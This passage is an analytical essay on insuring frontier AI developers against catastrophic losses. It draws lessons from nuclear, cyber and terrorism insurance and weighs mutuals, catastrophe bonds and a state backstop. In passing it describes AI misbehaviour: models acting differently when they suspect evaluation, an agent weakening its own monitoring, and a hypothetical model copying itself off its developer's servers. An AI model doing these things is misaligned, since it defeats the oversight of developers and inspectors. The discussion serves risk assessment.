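Trout argues that it did work, citing a study that found insurers' premiums implied a serious accident about once in 400 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year). A 1975 government study had put the rate of core meltdowns at one in 20,000 reactor-years. Trout says later accident data showed the insurers were closer to the truth.

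The 1-in-400 figure comes from *Design, Costs, and Acceptability of an Electric Utility Self-Insurance Pool* (Chernick, Fairley and colleagues, 1981). Insurers had not published a probability, so Chernick and colleagues inferred one from premiums. For example, the main commercial pool charged between $1 million and $1.75 million a year for $300 million of property cover on a reactor. They deducted 30% for expenses and assumed that 75% of the remainder was for losses that would use up the whole limit, which leaves between $525,000 and about $919,000. Dividing by $300 million gives an annual chance of such a loss of between 1 in 571 and 1 in 327. After adjusting for investment income and other details, and doing a similar calculation for liability cover, they settled on about 1 in 400, with extremes of 1 in 750 and 1 in 200.

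However, those 1981 prices were set after the March 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. By early 1981, commercial reactors of the main American type had run for 517 reactor-years, or 416 without the smallest ones, and had suffered one such accident. One accident in 416 reactor-years is roughly 1 in 400, which anyone could have calculated without the prices. The 75% also came mostly from Three Mile Island, so the accident influenced both the prices and how they were interpreted.

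The figures also aren't strictly comparable with those in the government's study, as Chernick and colleagues caution. A property insurer pays for expensive damage whether or not the core melts.

*Nuclear Liability After Three Mile Island* (Wood, 1981) offers a fairer test because it uses liability prices from 1973, six years before the accident. Herbert Denenberg, a former insurance commissioner of Pennsylvania, had analyzed them for a licensing hearing on the Three Mile Island plant. Insurers charged $32,500 for the first $1 million of cover on a typical reactor. The price fell for each further layer until it reached $1,000 per million for all cover between $40 million and the $95 million maximum. About 58% of the premium was available for claims.

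Damage claims from Three Mile Island were settled for $25 million. For a loss of that size, 1973 insurance prices implied a chance of about 1 in 1,060 per reactor-year, while the government's study implied 1 in 33,000. The accident came after about 500 reactor-years, so the insurers' estimate was off by a factor of about two and the government's by a factor of 66. The chance of such an accident within 500 reactor-years was about 38% at the insurers' rate and 1.5% at the government's.

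This is evidence in the insurers' favor, but it rests on one accident in 500 reactor-years. At the 95% confidence level, that is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 1 in 90 to 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year. The accident counts against the government's figure but doesn't show that the insurers' figure was right.

The price of the top layers may have been the minimum insurers would accept rather than an estimate of probability. Wood reports that the general manager of the nuclear pools said no company would tie up its money for less than $1,000 per million of cover. Insurers also tend to charge extra for unfamiliar risks, so they will seem to have shown foresight whenever one of those risks turns out badly.

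To support the insurers' accuracy, Trout cites *Status Report on Changes in the Probability of a Core Damage Accident* (Taylor, 1992), a memo from a senior official at the US nuclear regulator. Taylor uses near misses to show that reactors became safer after the 1970s, and is confident in that trend but warns of large uncertainties in the absolute rate, which Trout's comparison depends on.

At best, the record shows that the nuclear insurers did well on a liability loss of $25 million and a property loss of $300 million, in the dollars of the time. They refused to sell more than $95 million of liability cover in 1973, so their prices are not reliable evidence about worse accidents. Their record gives some reason to think that engineers and cautious underwriters could price the first few hundred million dollars of a frontier developer's risk, but it doesn't show that they could price $50 billion.

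### Cyberattacks, pandemics and terrorism

Trout also looks at three other kinds of catastrophe and concludes that insurers competently price dangers they recognize but can't measure precisely ("known unknowns"), but fail badly on dangers they haven't considered ("unknown unknowns").

Trout counts catastrophic cyberattacks as known unknowns. The NotPetya malware cost insurers about $3 billion in 2017, yet claims on American cyber policies that year came to only 32.4% of premiums. That figure understates insurers' losses from the attack, because some of the largest claims fell on property policies. Trout acknowledges that exclusions and low limits for the worst scenarios also helped keep cyber insurance profitable.

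Cyber insurers' loss ratios then rose sharply in 2020 and 2021. Trout attributes the rise to COVID-19, since criminals exploited frightened people and hurried moves to working from home, and so treats it as a failure to foresee a pandemic. That may be right, but it also excludes the two worst years when judging the insurers' record. A buyer of cyber insurance would care only that the insurers had charged too little.

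Life insurers had long modeled epidemics and held capital for them, and they coped fairly well with the pandemic. Insurers that covered businesses for lost income took heavy losses. They knew that pandemics happened, but they had not expected governments to respond with long lockdowns, and courts rejected some of the exclusions they had relied on.

AI insurers could overlook losses caused by a government's response to an attack. An underwriter might estimate the damage from a cyberattack that used a frontier model but forget that a government could order the developer to switch the model off. Thousands of businesses that depended on the model would then lose access to it, even if the attack did not affect them directly.

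Terrorism is the clearest example of insurers failing to price a catastrophic risk. Before September 11, American insurers usually included terrorism cover in commercial policies at no extra charge. The attacks cost them $32.5 billion. Afterwards, they excluded terrorism or charged far more for it, and the price of each dollar of cover at Chicago's O'Hare Airport rose more than 275-fold. Insurers now use terrorism risk models, which underwriters describe as very uncertain but better than nothing.

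Trout's distinction is useful, but it is much easier to apply after the event. Terrorism was a known risk in 2001, and earlier attacks had cost hundreds of millions of dollars, but American insurers had barely reacted. AI catastrophes are in a similar position today. Experts have named misuse, infrastructure failure and loss of control, so in one sense they are known unknowns. But naming these risks won't help if insurers leave them covered under ordinary policies without charging for them.

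### Why AI is harder than reactors

America's dozens of nuclear reactors changed slowly and had 500 years of combined experience by 1981. Five frontier developers would need a century to build up as much, and their products change within months. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers by itself. Trout and colleagues report that Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, used it to ship 423 security fixes that month, compared with 258 in all of 2025. An insurer that priced a developer's cyber risk in January would have been covering a very different risk by May.

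One advantage of having few customers is that insurers can examine each one closely. Trout reports that insurers give disproportionate attention to policies with limits above about $100 million. They could afford to keep a team of engineers at each of five developers, which would be impractical for a thousand retailers.

People also attack AI systems deliberately. Unlike a worn valve, an attacker adapts to inspection by looking for whatever the last test missed. Trout and colleagues cite a campaign, reported in November 2025, in which Chinese state-backed hackers used Claude against dozens of targets and automated 80% to 90% of the tactical work. A developer's record of blocking attackers is a weak guide to how well it will block them next year, because attackers can study that record too.

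A model may also behave differently in a test than in real use. During tests, models sometimes write that they may be in an evaluation. This doesn't prove that they behave better because of it, but if they do, their test results will overstate how well they behave in real use. Running more tests of the same kind can make up for a small sample but won't correct this bias, because it would only measure more precisely how the model behaves when it suspects a test.

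Underwriters can partly get around this by using records of real work, where the model has less reason to suspect a test. They may learn from these records how often agents exceed their instructions, but they won't learn how a model would behave in a situation that has never come up, such as its first real chance to copy itself off the developer's computers.

### What near misses can teach an underwriter

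Nuclear regulators also had few accidents to learn from, so they studied near misses. The US regulator, the NRC, started its program after a committee that reviewed the government's 1975 study recommended making more use of operating data.

In the method Taylor describes, analysts take an event that could have led to core damage, work out what else would have had to go wrong, and estimate the probability that it would have. They then add up these probabilities for each year and divide by the number of reactor-years. A fire at the Browns Ferry plant made up 93% of the total for 1975. In the 1980s, the most serious near misses disappeared while minor ones continued at about the same rate, so someone who only counted incidents could have missed the improvement.

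An underwriter could learn from AI developers' near misses too. For example, if a developer's agent broke into a government data portal in June but did little damage, and the government didn't hear about it until September, an insurer might pay little or nothing.

An underwriter would probably find the three-month delay most useful, because it would give a rough idea of how quickly outsiders would learn about a more serious incident. The underwriter could also ask when the developer's staff first noticed the breach, who decided what to do, and what had changed since. Munich Re asks these questions about a fraud model that has begun to drift, and the developer can answer them with dates and records.

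Estimating a probability from a near miss is harder. For example, an agent might take a routine instruction as permission to weaken the software that monitors it, and the developer might investigate without finding out why the agent did so.

Suppose three more safeguards had to fail before such an agent caused serious harm, and each fails one time in ten. If they fail independently, the chance of harm is 1 in 1,000. But if whatever led the agent to weaken the monitoring would also get it past the other three, the chance could be as high as 1 in 10. Reactor analysts can study how pumps, valves and power supplies depend on one another, but an underwriter who doesn't know why the agent acted as it did can't choose between the two figures or tell whether the developer has fixed the problem.

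Reactor models also had gaps. GAO, the US Congress's audit office, warned that because there was little data on actual accidents, the NRC should use probability estimates to supplement its engineering analysis and not as the main basis for its decisions. This is also good advice for AI underwriters, who have even less data.

Underwriters also have to be careful about how they use disclosures. A developer that reports no incidents may be safer than one that reports twenty, or it may not be looking for them. If an insurer raised the premium for every reported incident, developers would have a reason not to report them. Trout and colleagues warn that companies already suppress the findings of investigations so that nobody can use them as evidence of negligence, and they recommend an anonymous reporting system like the one NASA runs for aviation. An insurer could also make prompt reporting a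 condition of cover and penalize only the incidents that a developer hid or failed to investigate.

### Estimating, ranking and requiring precautions

An underwriter normally estimates the chance of a loss, charges riskier customers more, and requires certain precautions. Nobody can reliably estimate the chance of a societal-scale loss, but the other two steps need less information.

An underwriter can rank developers by safety if it knows which is riskier, but it also needs a rough idea of how much riskier before it can charge them different premiums. Suppose two developers must share a $600 million annual bill for joint cover, and inspectors judge one twice as likely as the other to cause a disaster. The riskier developer should pay $400 million and the safer one $200 million, whether their chances of causing a disaster are 2% and 1% or 0.2% and 0.1%. The underwriter would still need those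 chances to know whether $600 million was the right total.

Nuclear insurance offers some evidence that ranking is possible. American Nuclear Insurers, the pool that covers liability at US plants, inspects each site and gives it an engineering rating, which can add a surcharge to the premium. Trout reports that these ratings correlate with the regulator's reports and with a largely private safety index kept by the nuclear industry's inspection body. This shows that different inspectors tend to agree on which plants are well run, but there have been too few meltdowns to check whether badly rated plants have more of them.

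A ranking of frontier developers would be just as hard to check against disasters. With five developers, a random ranking would have a one-in-five chance of placing last the developer that has the next accident. For years, the best available check may be whether teams of inspectors who can't see each other's results rank the developers in the same order. AISI's and Gray Swan's tests for cheating covered different models and tasks, so they can't yet serve as such a check.

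Trout notes that if even a rough ranking proves impossible, insurers can still base premiums on the scale of a company's operations and the sector its products serve. Such a premium gives a developer some reason to expand more slowly but no reason to be more careful.

Requiring precautions depends less on probability, at least when the precautions are cheap. If a precaution costs $20 million a year and halves the chance of a $50 billion loss, it is worth the money when the chance without it is above 1 in 1,250 per year. People who put that chance at 1 in 100 and at 1 in 1,000 would both want it. If the same precaution cost $200 million a year, they would disagree, because it would be worthwhile only if the chance were above 1 in 125.

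An underwriter still has to know that a precaution works and be able to verify that the developer has taken it. Many basic measures meet both conditions. An underwriter doesn't need to know the probability of disaster to see that an agent shouldn't be able to turn off its own monitoring, and an inspector can test whether it can. Trout suggests that AI insurers could require particular defenses against prompt injection, much as cyber insurers require multi-factor authentication.

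Some evidence suggests that this can reduce large losses. Trout cites studies in which insurance appeared to reduce catastrophic pollution, such as leaks from storage tanks, though it sometimes increased small and frequent pollution. The result is encouraging, but it may not carry over to frontier models, because storage tanks are numerous and engineers know why they leak. Liability insurers can also cut their losses more cheaply by helping policyholders fight lawsuits, which Trout calls the most severe way insurance can fail as a form of regulation.

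The insurer's own coverage limit weakens its incentive further. If the chance of disaster is 1% a year, halving it with the same $20 million precaution is worth $250 million a year to society. An insurer with a $500 million limit would save only $2.5 million a year in expected claims, so that is about the largest discount it could offer, and no developer would spend $20 million to get it. The insurer would have to make the precaution a condition of cover, and a developer that objected could go without insurance unless the law required it.

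Deciding whether the most expensive precautions are worthwhile requires an estimate of how likely a catastrophe is. Suppose that delaying a new model by several months would cost its developer $2 billion and halve the chance of a $50 billion loss. The delay would be worthwhile only if the chance of that loss without it were above 8%. Informed people disagree about whether it is, and years of underwriting refund agents don't give an underwriter the knowledge to settle the question.

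## Who could underwrite frontier developers beneath a state backstop

By October 2025, OpenAI had arranged up to $300 million of insurance against new AI risks through the broker Aon, according to a Financial Times report cited by Insurance Journal. Another source in that report called the figure much too high. Even $300 million was only 0.5% of the $60 billion OpenAI had raised from investors, according to Semafor's *Insurers grapple with covering AI claims* (2025).

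PYMNTS reports that OpenAI also discussed using investors' money to set up a captive, an insurer owned by the company it insures. A captive sets money aside for claims and can buy reinsurance, but it doesn't itself spread the risk. Unless it buys reinsurance, nobody outside the company has to judge how careful the company is.

Anthropic has already had a loss that its insurance didn't fully cover. In 2025 it agreed to pay $1.5 billion in what EconoFact calls the largest copyright settlement in history. That is five times OpenAI's reported insurance cover. Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, adds that Anthropic has promised to cover some other parties' losses without a cap, and that insurance for its directors and officers is getting more expensive.

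These details come from the document Anthropic filed on October 26, 2026 to sell shares to the public. In it, Anthropic warns that its current policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" (Zeballos-Roig, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*, 2026). It also warns that the whole insurance industry may lack the capacity or expertise to cover a catastrophe (EconoTimes, *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity*, 2026).

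Companies list almost every conceivable danger in such filings, so the warning is weak evidence by itself. But Aon's Kevin Kalinich made much the same point about capacity a year earlier. The lack of expertise may be harder to fix, because a government can borrow money after a disaster but can't quickly find people who know how to underwrite an AI developer.

### Losses larger than a company can pay

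A company is judgment-proof against a loss if it doesn't have the assets to pay for it. Suppose a developer has $20 billion and a 1% chance per year of causing $50 billion of harm, and a precaution that costs $150 million a year would halve that chance. The precaution is worth taking because it would prevent $250 million of harm a year on average. But the developer can't lose more than its $20 billion, so the precaution would save it only $100 million a year on average, and it has a financial reason to skip it.

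Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts Anthropic's funds at $131 billion. That would cover a $50 billion loss in full but only about a quarter of a $500 billion loss. Mowshowitz also counts about $800 billion of computing commitments, so Anthropic might have much less cash left by the time a court ordered it to pay.

Developers may take care for other reasons. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the company as a public benefit corporation, which must balance its stockholders' profits against the interests of the people its conduct affects. Mowshowitz thinks the company plays down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety. An underwriter would struggle to quantify either view.

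Compulsory insurance addresses the problem by turning a loss that the company might never pay in full into an annual bill. If the law required the $20 billion developer to carry $50 billion of cover, and the premium reflected the risk, the precaution would cut its premium by about $250 million, so the developer would have good reason to spend the $150 million. It wouldn't buy that much cover voluntarily, since most of the premium would go towards protecting other people from a loss it could never pay for anyway.

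Trout cites strong evidence from environmental accidents that companies can be judgment-proof, and some evidence that compulsory insurance helps. The main study of compulsory insurance concerns oil and gas drillers, many of them small companies. Frontier developers are fewer and richer, and their precautions are harder to inspect. If an insurer can't tell which developers are careful, it won't charge them lower premiums for their care.

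A government could instead require developers to hold a minimum amount of assets. Trout notes that theory tends to favor an asset requirement when a company mainly controls how likely an accident is, and insurance when the company mainly controls how bad the accident would be. An asset requirement needs no underwriter, which is an advantage if no good one exists. But Anthropic could meet a $100 billion requirement today without changing how it operates.

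Liability insurance pays only if the insured company is legally responsible. In an earlier paper, Trout proposed making frontier developers, and nobody else, liable for catastrophic accidents without proof of fault. An underwriter would then have to assess only the developer instead of everyone who had built on its model, but those other businesses would have less reason to be careful. The proposal would cap liability well above what a developer could pay. Trout doubted that a cap far above $200 billion would make developers more careful, and expected it only to make them do less.

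### Who pays as the loss grows

No private insurer will sell $50 billion of cover, so any such scheme needs several layers of money, which insurers call a tower. For societal-scale losses, Trout and colleagues suggest adding a mutual owned by the frontier developers, catastrophe bonds and a government backstop. Private insurers would pay first and the government last. With invented boundaries, the tower might work like this:

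| Layer | Who pays | $5 billion loss | $50 billion loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| First $500 million | Private insurers | $0.5 billion | $0.5 billion |
| Next $9.5 billion | Developers' mutual or bondholders | $4.5 billion | $9.5 billion |
| Above $10 billion | Government | Nothing | $40 billion |

A mutual of five developers would probably not save enough to cover the middle layer before one of them had a disaster. If it collected $600 million a year, it would need about 16 years to reach $9.5 billion. If each member had a 1% chance of a disaster per year, the chance that none would have one in those 16 years would be about 45%.

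It could instead collect money from its members after a disaster, as the US nuclear scheme does. Private insurers pay first, then all the reactor operators contribute, and Congress decides what to do about any losses beyond that. The insurers' engineers, the industry's own inspection body and the federal regulator all inspect the plants.

A developer's promise to pay the mutual after a disaster is less reliable in AI, because a disaster at one developer could scare customers and investors away from all five just as the mutual asked them for billions.

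Catastrophe bonds avoid this because investors hand over the money in advance. A trust might hold $1 billion in safe assets and pay the investors interest, plus an extra 6% a year for the risk. If a specified disaster happens, they lose their money, which goes to pay claims. At a 1% annual chance of disaster, the extra interest would cost $60 million a year, six times the expected loss. The contract also has to define the disaster. Wind speed is easy to measure, but proving that a model caused more than $500 million of damage could take years in court. Bondholders don't inspect developers, so they would still need someone else's estimate of the risk.

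One reason to arrange all this in advance is that insurers may stop selling cover after a disaster. Trout and colleagues warn that about $100 billion of direct damage could reduce GDP by several trillion dollars if it set off a slowdown and insurers withdrew. After September 11, the loss of terrorism insurance froze construction and grounded aircraft. A backstop gives insurers less reason to leave, but a free one would give developers less reason to be careful, so the government should charge for it.

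The tower also leaves the insurers who assess the risk with little of the loss. In the $50 billion disaster, private insurers pay 1% of the loss and the government pays 80%. Halving a 1% annual chance of disaster would save the insurer of the bottom layer only $2.5 million a year in expected claims. If it also had to bear 5% of the government's layer, it would save $12.5 million a year, which is still small beside the benefit to the public but could pay for a good inspection team.

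### What the state would need an underwriter to decide

The underwriter would first have to settle who is eligible and when cover begins. Cover would have to start with training, and include models that a developer never plans to release, because a model could cause serious harm before it goes on sale. In one of Trout's examples, a model copies itself to outside servers during testing and commits serious cybercrimes before anyone shuts it down.

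The total premium would depend on the chance of a catastrophe, which nobody can estimate well, so setting it would be partly a political choice. An underwriter could still divide that total among the developers by ranking how risky they are.

An underwriter could probably do the most good through the conditions it attaches to cover. According to EconoTimes, Anthropic told investors that it might delay or restrict a model if tests showed a need, and that this could hurt it against competitors. A condition that applied to every insured developer would remove much of that disadvantage. Some developers may welcome such a condition. Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic slams the brakes on AI development (again). Should we be worried?*, reports that Anthropic delayed training its next model and asked for mandatory checks, though it might be less willing to accept a particular check that it expected to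 fail.

Withdrawing cover is the hardest decision because, if the law requires insurance, cancelling a policy forces the developer to stop. It would also leave the public without cover for models already in use. Under a safer rule, the insurer would keep covering existing models but refuse to cover new training until the developer fixed the problem. Even then, a government would probably want to make the final decision before a private insurer could halt one of the country's largest technology companies.

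### Five candidates

The entries in this table are rough judgments, since nobody has yet done the job.

| Candidate | Technical skill | Access to models | Money at stake | Independence | Ability to refuse a client |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinsurer's research team | Strong on catastrophes, weaker on frontier models | By contract | High | High | High |
| Specialist MGA | Good on agents, unproven on developers | By contract | Usually low | Depends on its investors and clients | Low |
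| Developer-owned mutual | Potentially the best | Good, if rivals trust it | High | Low | Medium |
| Independent evaluators | High | By contract | None | Depends on who pays | None, since they only advise |
| Government staff | Varies by country | Strong, if the law grants it | Taxpayers' money | Free of developers, exposed to politics | High in law, lower in practice |

If five developers each paid a large reinsurer $24 million a year, the $120 million would be a small part of its income, so it would have little reason to be lenient to keep a client. The premiums would also pay for twenty specialists at $500,000 each and leave $110 million for claims and other costs. But the reinsurer might prefer to focus on hurricanes, where it earns far more, and it could leave the market after the first big loss.

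A specialist MGA might have the right staff, but with five equal clients it would lose a fifth of its income by refusing one. Other companies would also pay most of the claims. AIUC's ties to Anthropic are a further problem.

Members of a mutual have reason to watch each other. If one of five equal members causes a $10 billion loss that they all share, the other four pay $8 billion of it. Members also understand the technology better than any outsider. But no developer wants a competitor's engineers looking through its systems, so the mutual would need its own inspectors, with strict limits on what they could tell the members.

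Independent evaluators such as METR already test frontier models. Mowshowitz expects Anthropic to accept evaluators who work inside the company, which would give them better access than most insurers have. But evaluators lose no money when they are wrong, and those paid by the developer may worry about losing future work. It would be better for the insurer to choose and pay the evaluators.

In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed giving such firms more power. Governments would license private regulators and require AI companies to hire one. Companies could choose their regulator, so governments would have to catch any regulator that attracted clients by being lenient.

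A law could give government staff access to developers, and they could use classified information about weapons and hackers. Trout objected in 2024 that public agencies have too few resources and face no market discipline. More funding could fix the lack of resources. The lack of market discipline is harder to fix, because an official loses nothing personally by approving a dangerous developer but may face immediate political pressure for halting a popular one.

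A mixed arrangement looks better than any single candidate. Reinsurers and a mutual could provide the money and hire evaluators to run the tests, while the government guarantees access and decides when a developer must stop. Each party might assume another had done the checking, so one body would have to sign the final assessment and bear part of the loss if it was wrong.

### Trout's narrow mandate

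Trout wants the law to encourage one specialized insurer, ideally a mutual, that covers a few major developers for catastrophes that ordinary policies exclude. The law would also ban pure captives, which are insurers owned by a single developer to cover only itself. AIUC, Trout's employer, could gain from such a law but didn't fund the research.

The argument's premise is that insurance reduces harm mainly where companies were already taking too little care. The Institute for Law & AI gives the example of fireproofing a house, which also protects the neighbors. The owner has little reason to count that benefit, but an insurer that covers the whole street would count it because it also pays for the neighbors' fire losses.

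Frontier developers also have reasons to spend too little on preventing catastrophes. Safety research at one developer helps rivals that didn't pay for it, and a disaster at one would damage the reputation of all. Developers also compete for customers, and the company that pulls ahead may be the one that most underestimates the danger. A single insurer that covered them all would benefit from safety research at any of them, and no rival insurer could win its clients by scrutinizing them less.

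Trout calls the worse option a "broad, shallow and permissive" mandate, meaning one that covers many kinds of loss at low limits and lets developers use captives. Covering routine failures would add little because customers already punish them. If a coding agent keeps deleting databases, customers can switch to another agent. The victims of a model that escapes during testing were never customers, so they can't take their business elsewhere. A broad mandate would also make the insurer spend its time on small claims.

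With low limits, the premium would give a developer almost no incentive to reduce risk. Halving the chance of disaster would cut the premium by $2.5 million a year with $500 million of cover, compared with $100 million a year if the developer had to carry $20 billion. A captive would weaken the incentive further, because the developer would set its own premium and pay it to itself.

Much of this is persuasive, but it depends on whether the insurer can tell a careful developer from a careless one. If it can't, a deep mandate would mostly impose a large cost on developers without rewarding the careful ones.

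Some proposals would give that judgment to other people. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Gabriel Weil, a law professor who later contributed to AIUC's report, proposes letting courts add punitive damages when a modest accident could easily have been a catastrophe. A judge or jury would have to estimate how bad the accident could have been. They would have a real incident to study and experts from both sides, but they could make the estimate only after something had gone wrong.

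Trout's *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) also proposes that the government charge each developer a fee for its guarantee, based on a survey of experts, including the developers' own. The survey would pay people more for answers that are more common than respondents predicted, which is meant to reward honesty. The government could then draw on what insiders know without inspecting the developers. The survey wouldn't correct a mistake that most of the experts shared.

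### Objections to a single insurer

A mutual owned by developers might be lenient, because they would all benefit from lower premiums and may hesitate to punish a member when they could be next. Trout offers a counterexample, the US nuclear industry's inspection body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. When one utility ignored the institute's warnings, the institute went to the utility's board and the federal regulator, and the chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs.

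That is a good example of an industry body standing up to a member. Trout attributes the body's strength to peer pressure, a shared dependence on public trust, and the constant threat of government action. AI developers face peer pressure and share a dependence on public trust to some extent, but the threat of government action depends on politics. A mutual without a strong regulator behind it might have nobody to take its warnings to. Independent directors and a government seat on the board would help.

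A monopoly can also be lazy or overcharge, because its clients have no alternative. Trout suggests regulating its premiums or using a mutual, which can return any surplus to its members. Both measures address overcharging but do little about premiums that are too low. A regulator that tried to correct low premiums would need its own estimate of the risk. Letting reinsurers bid for a small share of each developer's cover would give the regulator an outside price for comparison.

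Lawmakers might also treat insurance as a reason not to regulate. Trout says it can't replace regulation, and expects a single insurer to lobby for stricter rules because they would reduce its claims. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* argues that cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature and never developed the checks that would let underwriters reduce risk instead of only pricing it. A government that waited for insurers to make AI safe could wait just as long. It could avoid this by keeping the power to stop a dangerous project, whether or not the developer had insurance.

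Finally, there may not be enough qualified inspectors. A single insurer would need fewer of them than several competing insurers would. If there were five developers and each needed six inspectors, one insurer could cover them all with 30 people, while three insurers that each examined all five would need 90. But all 30 could earn more at the companies they inspected, and an inspector who hopes to work for a developer may be reluctant to fail it. The report by Trout and colleagues has contributors from Anthropic, OpenAI, insurers, brokers and evaluation groups, which gives some idea of how closely people in this field already work together. High pay and a waiting period before inspectors could join a developer would reduce the conflict of interest, though the waiting period might also make it harder to recruit them.
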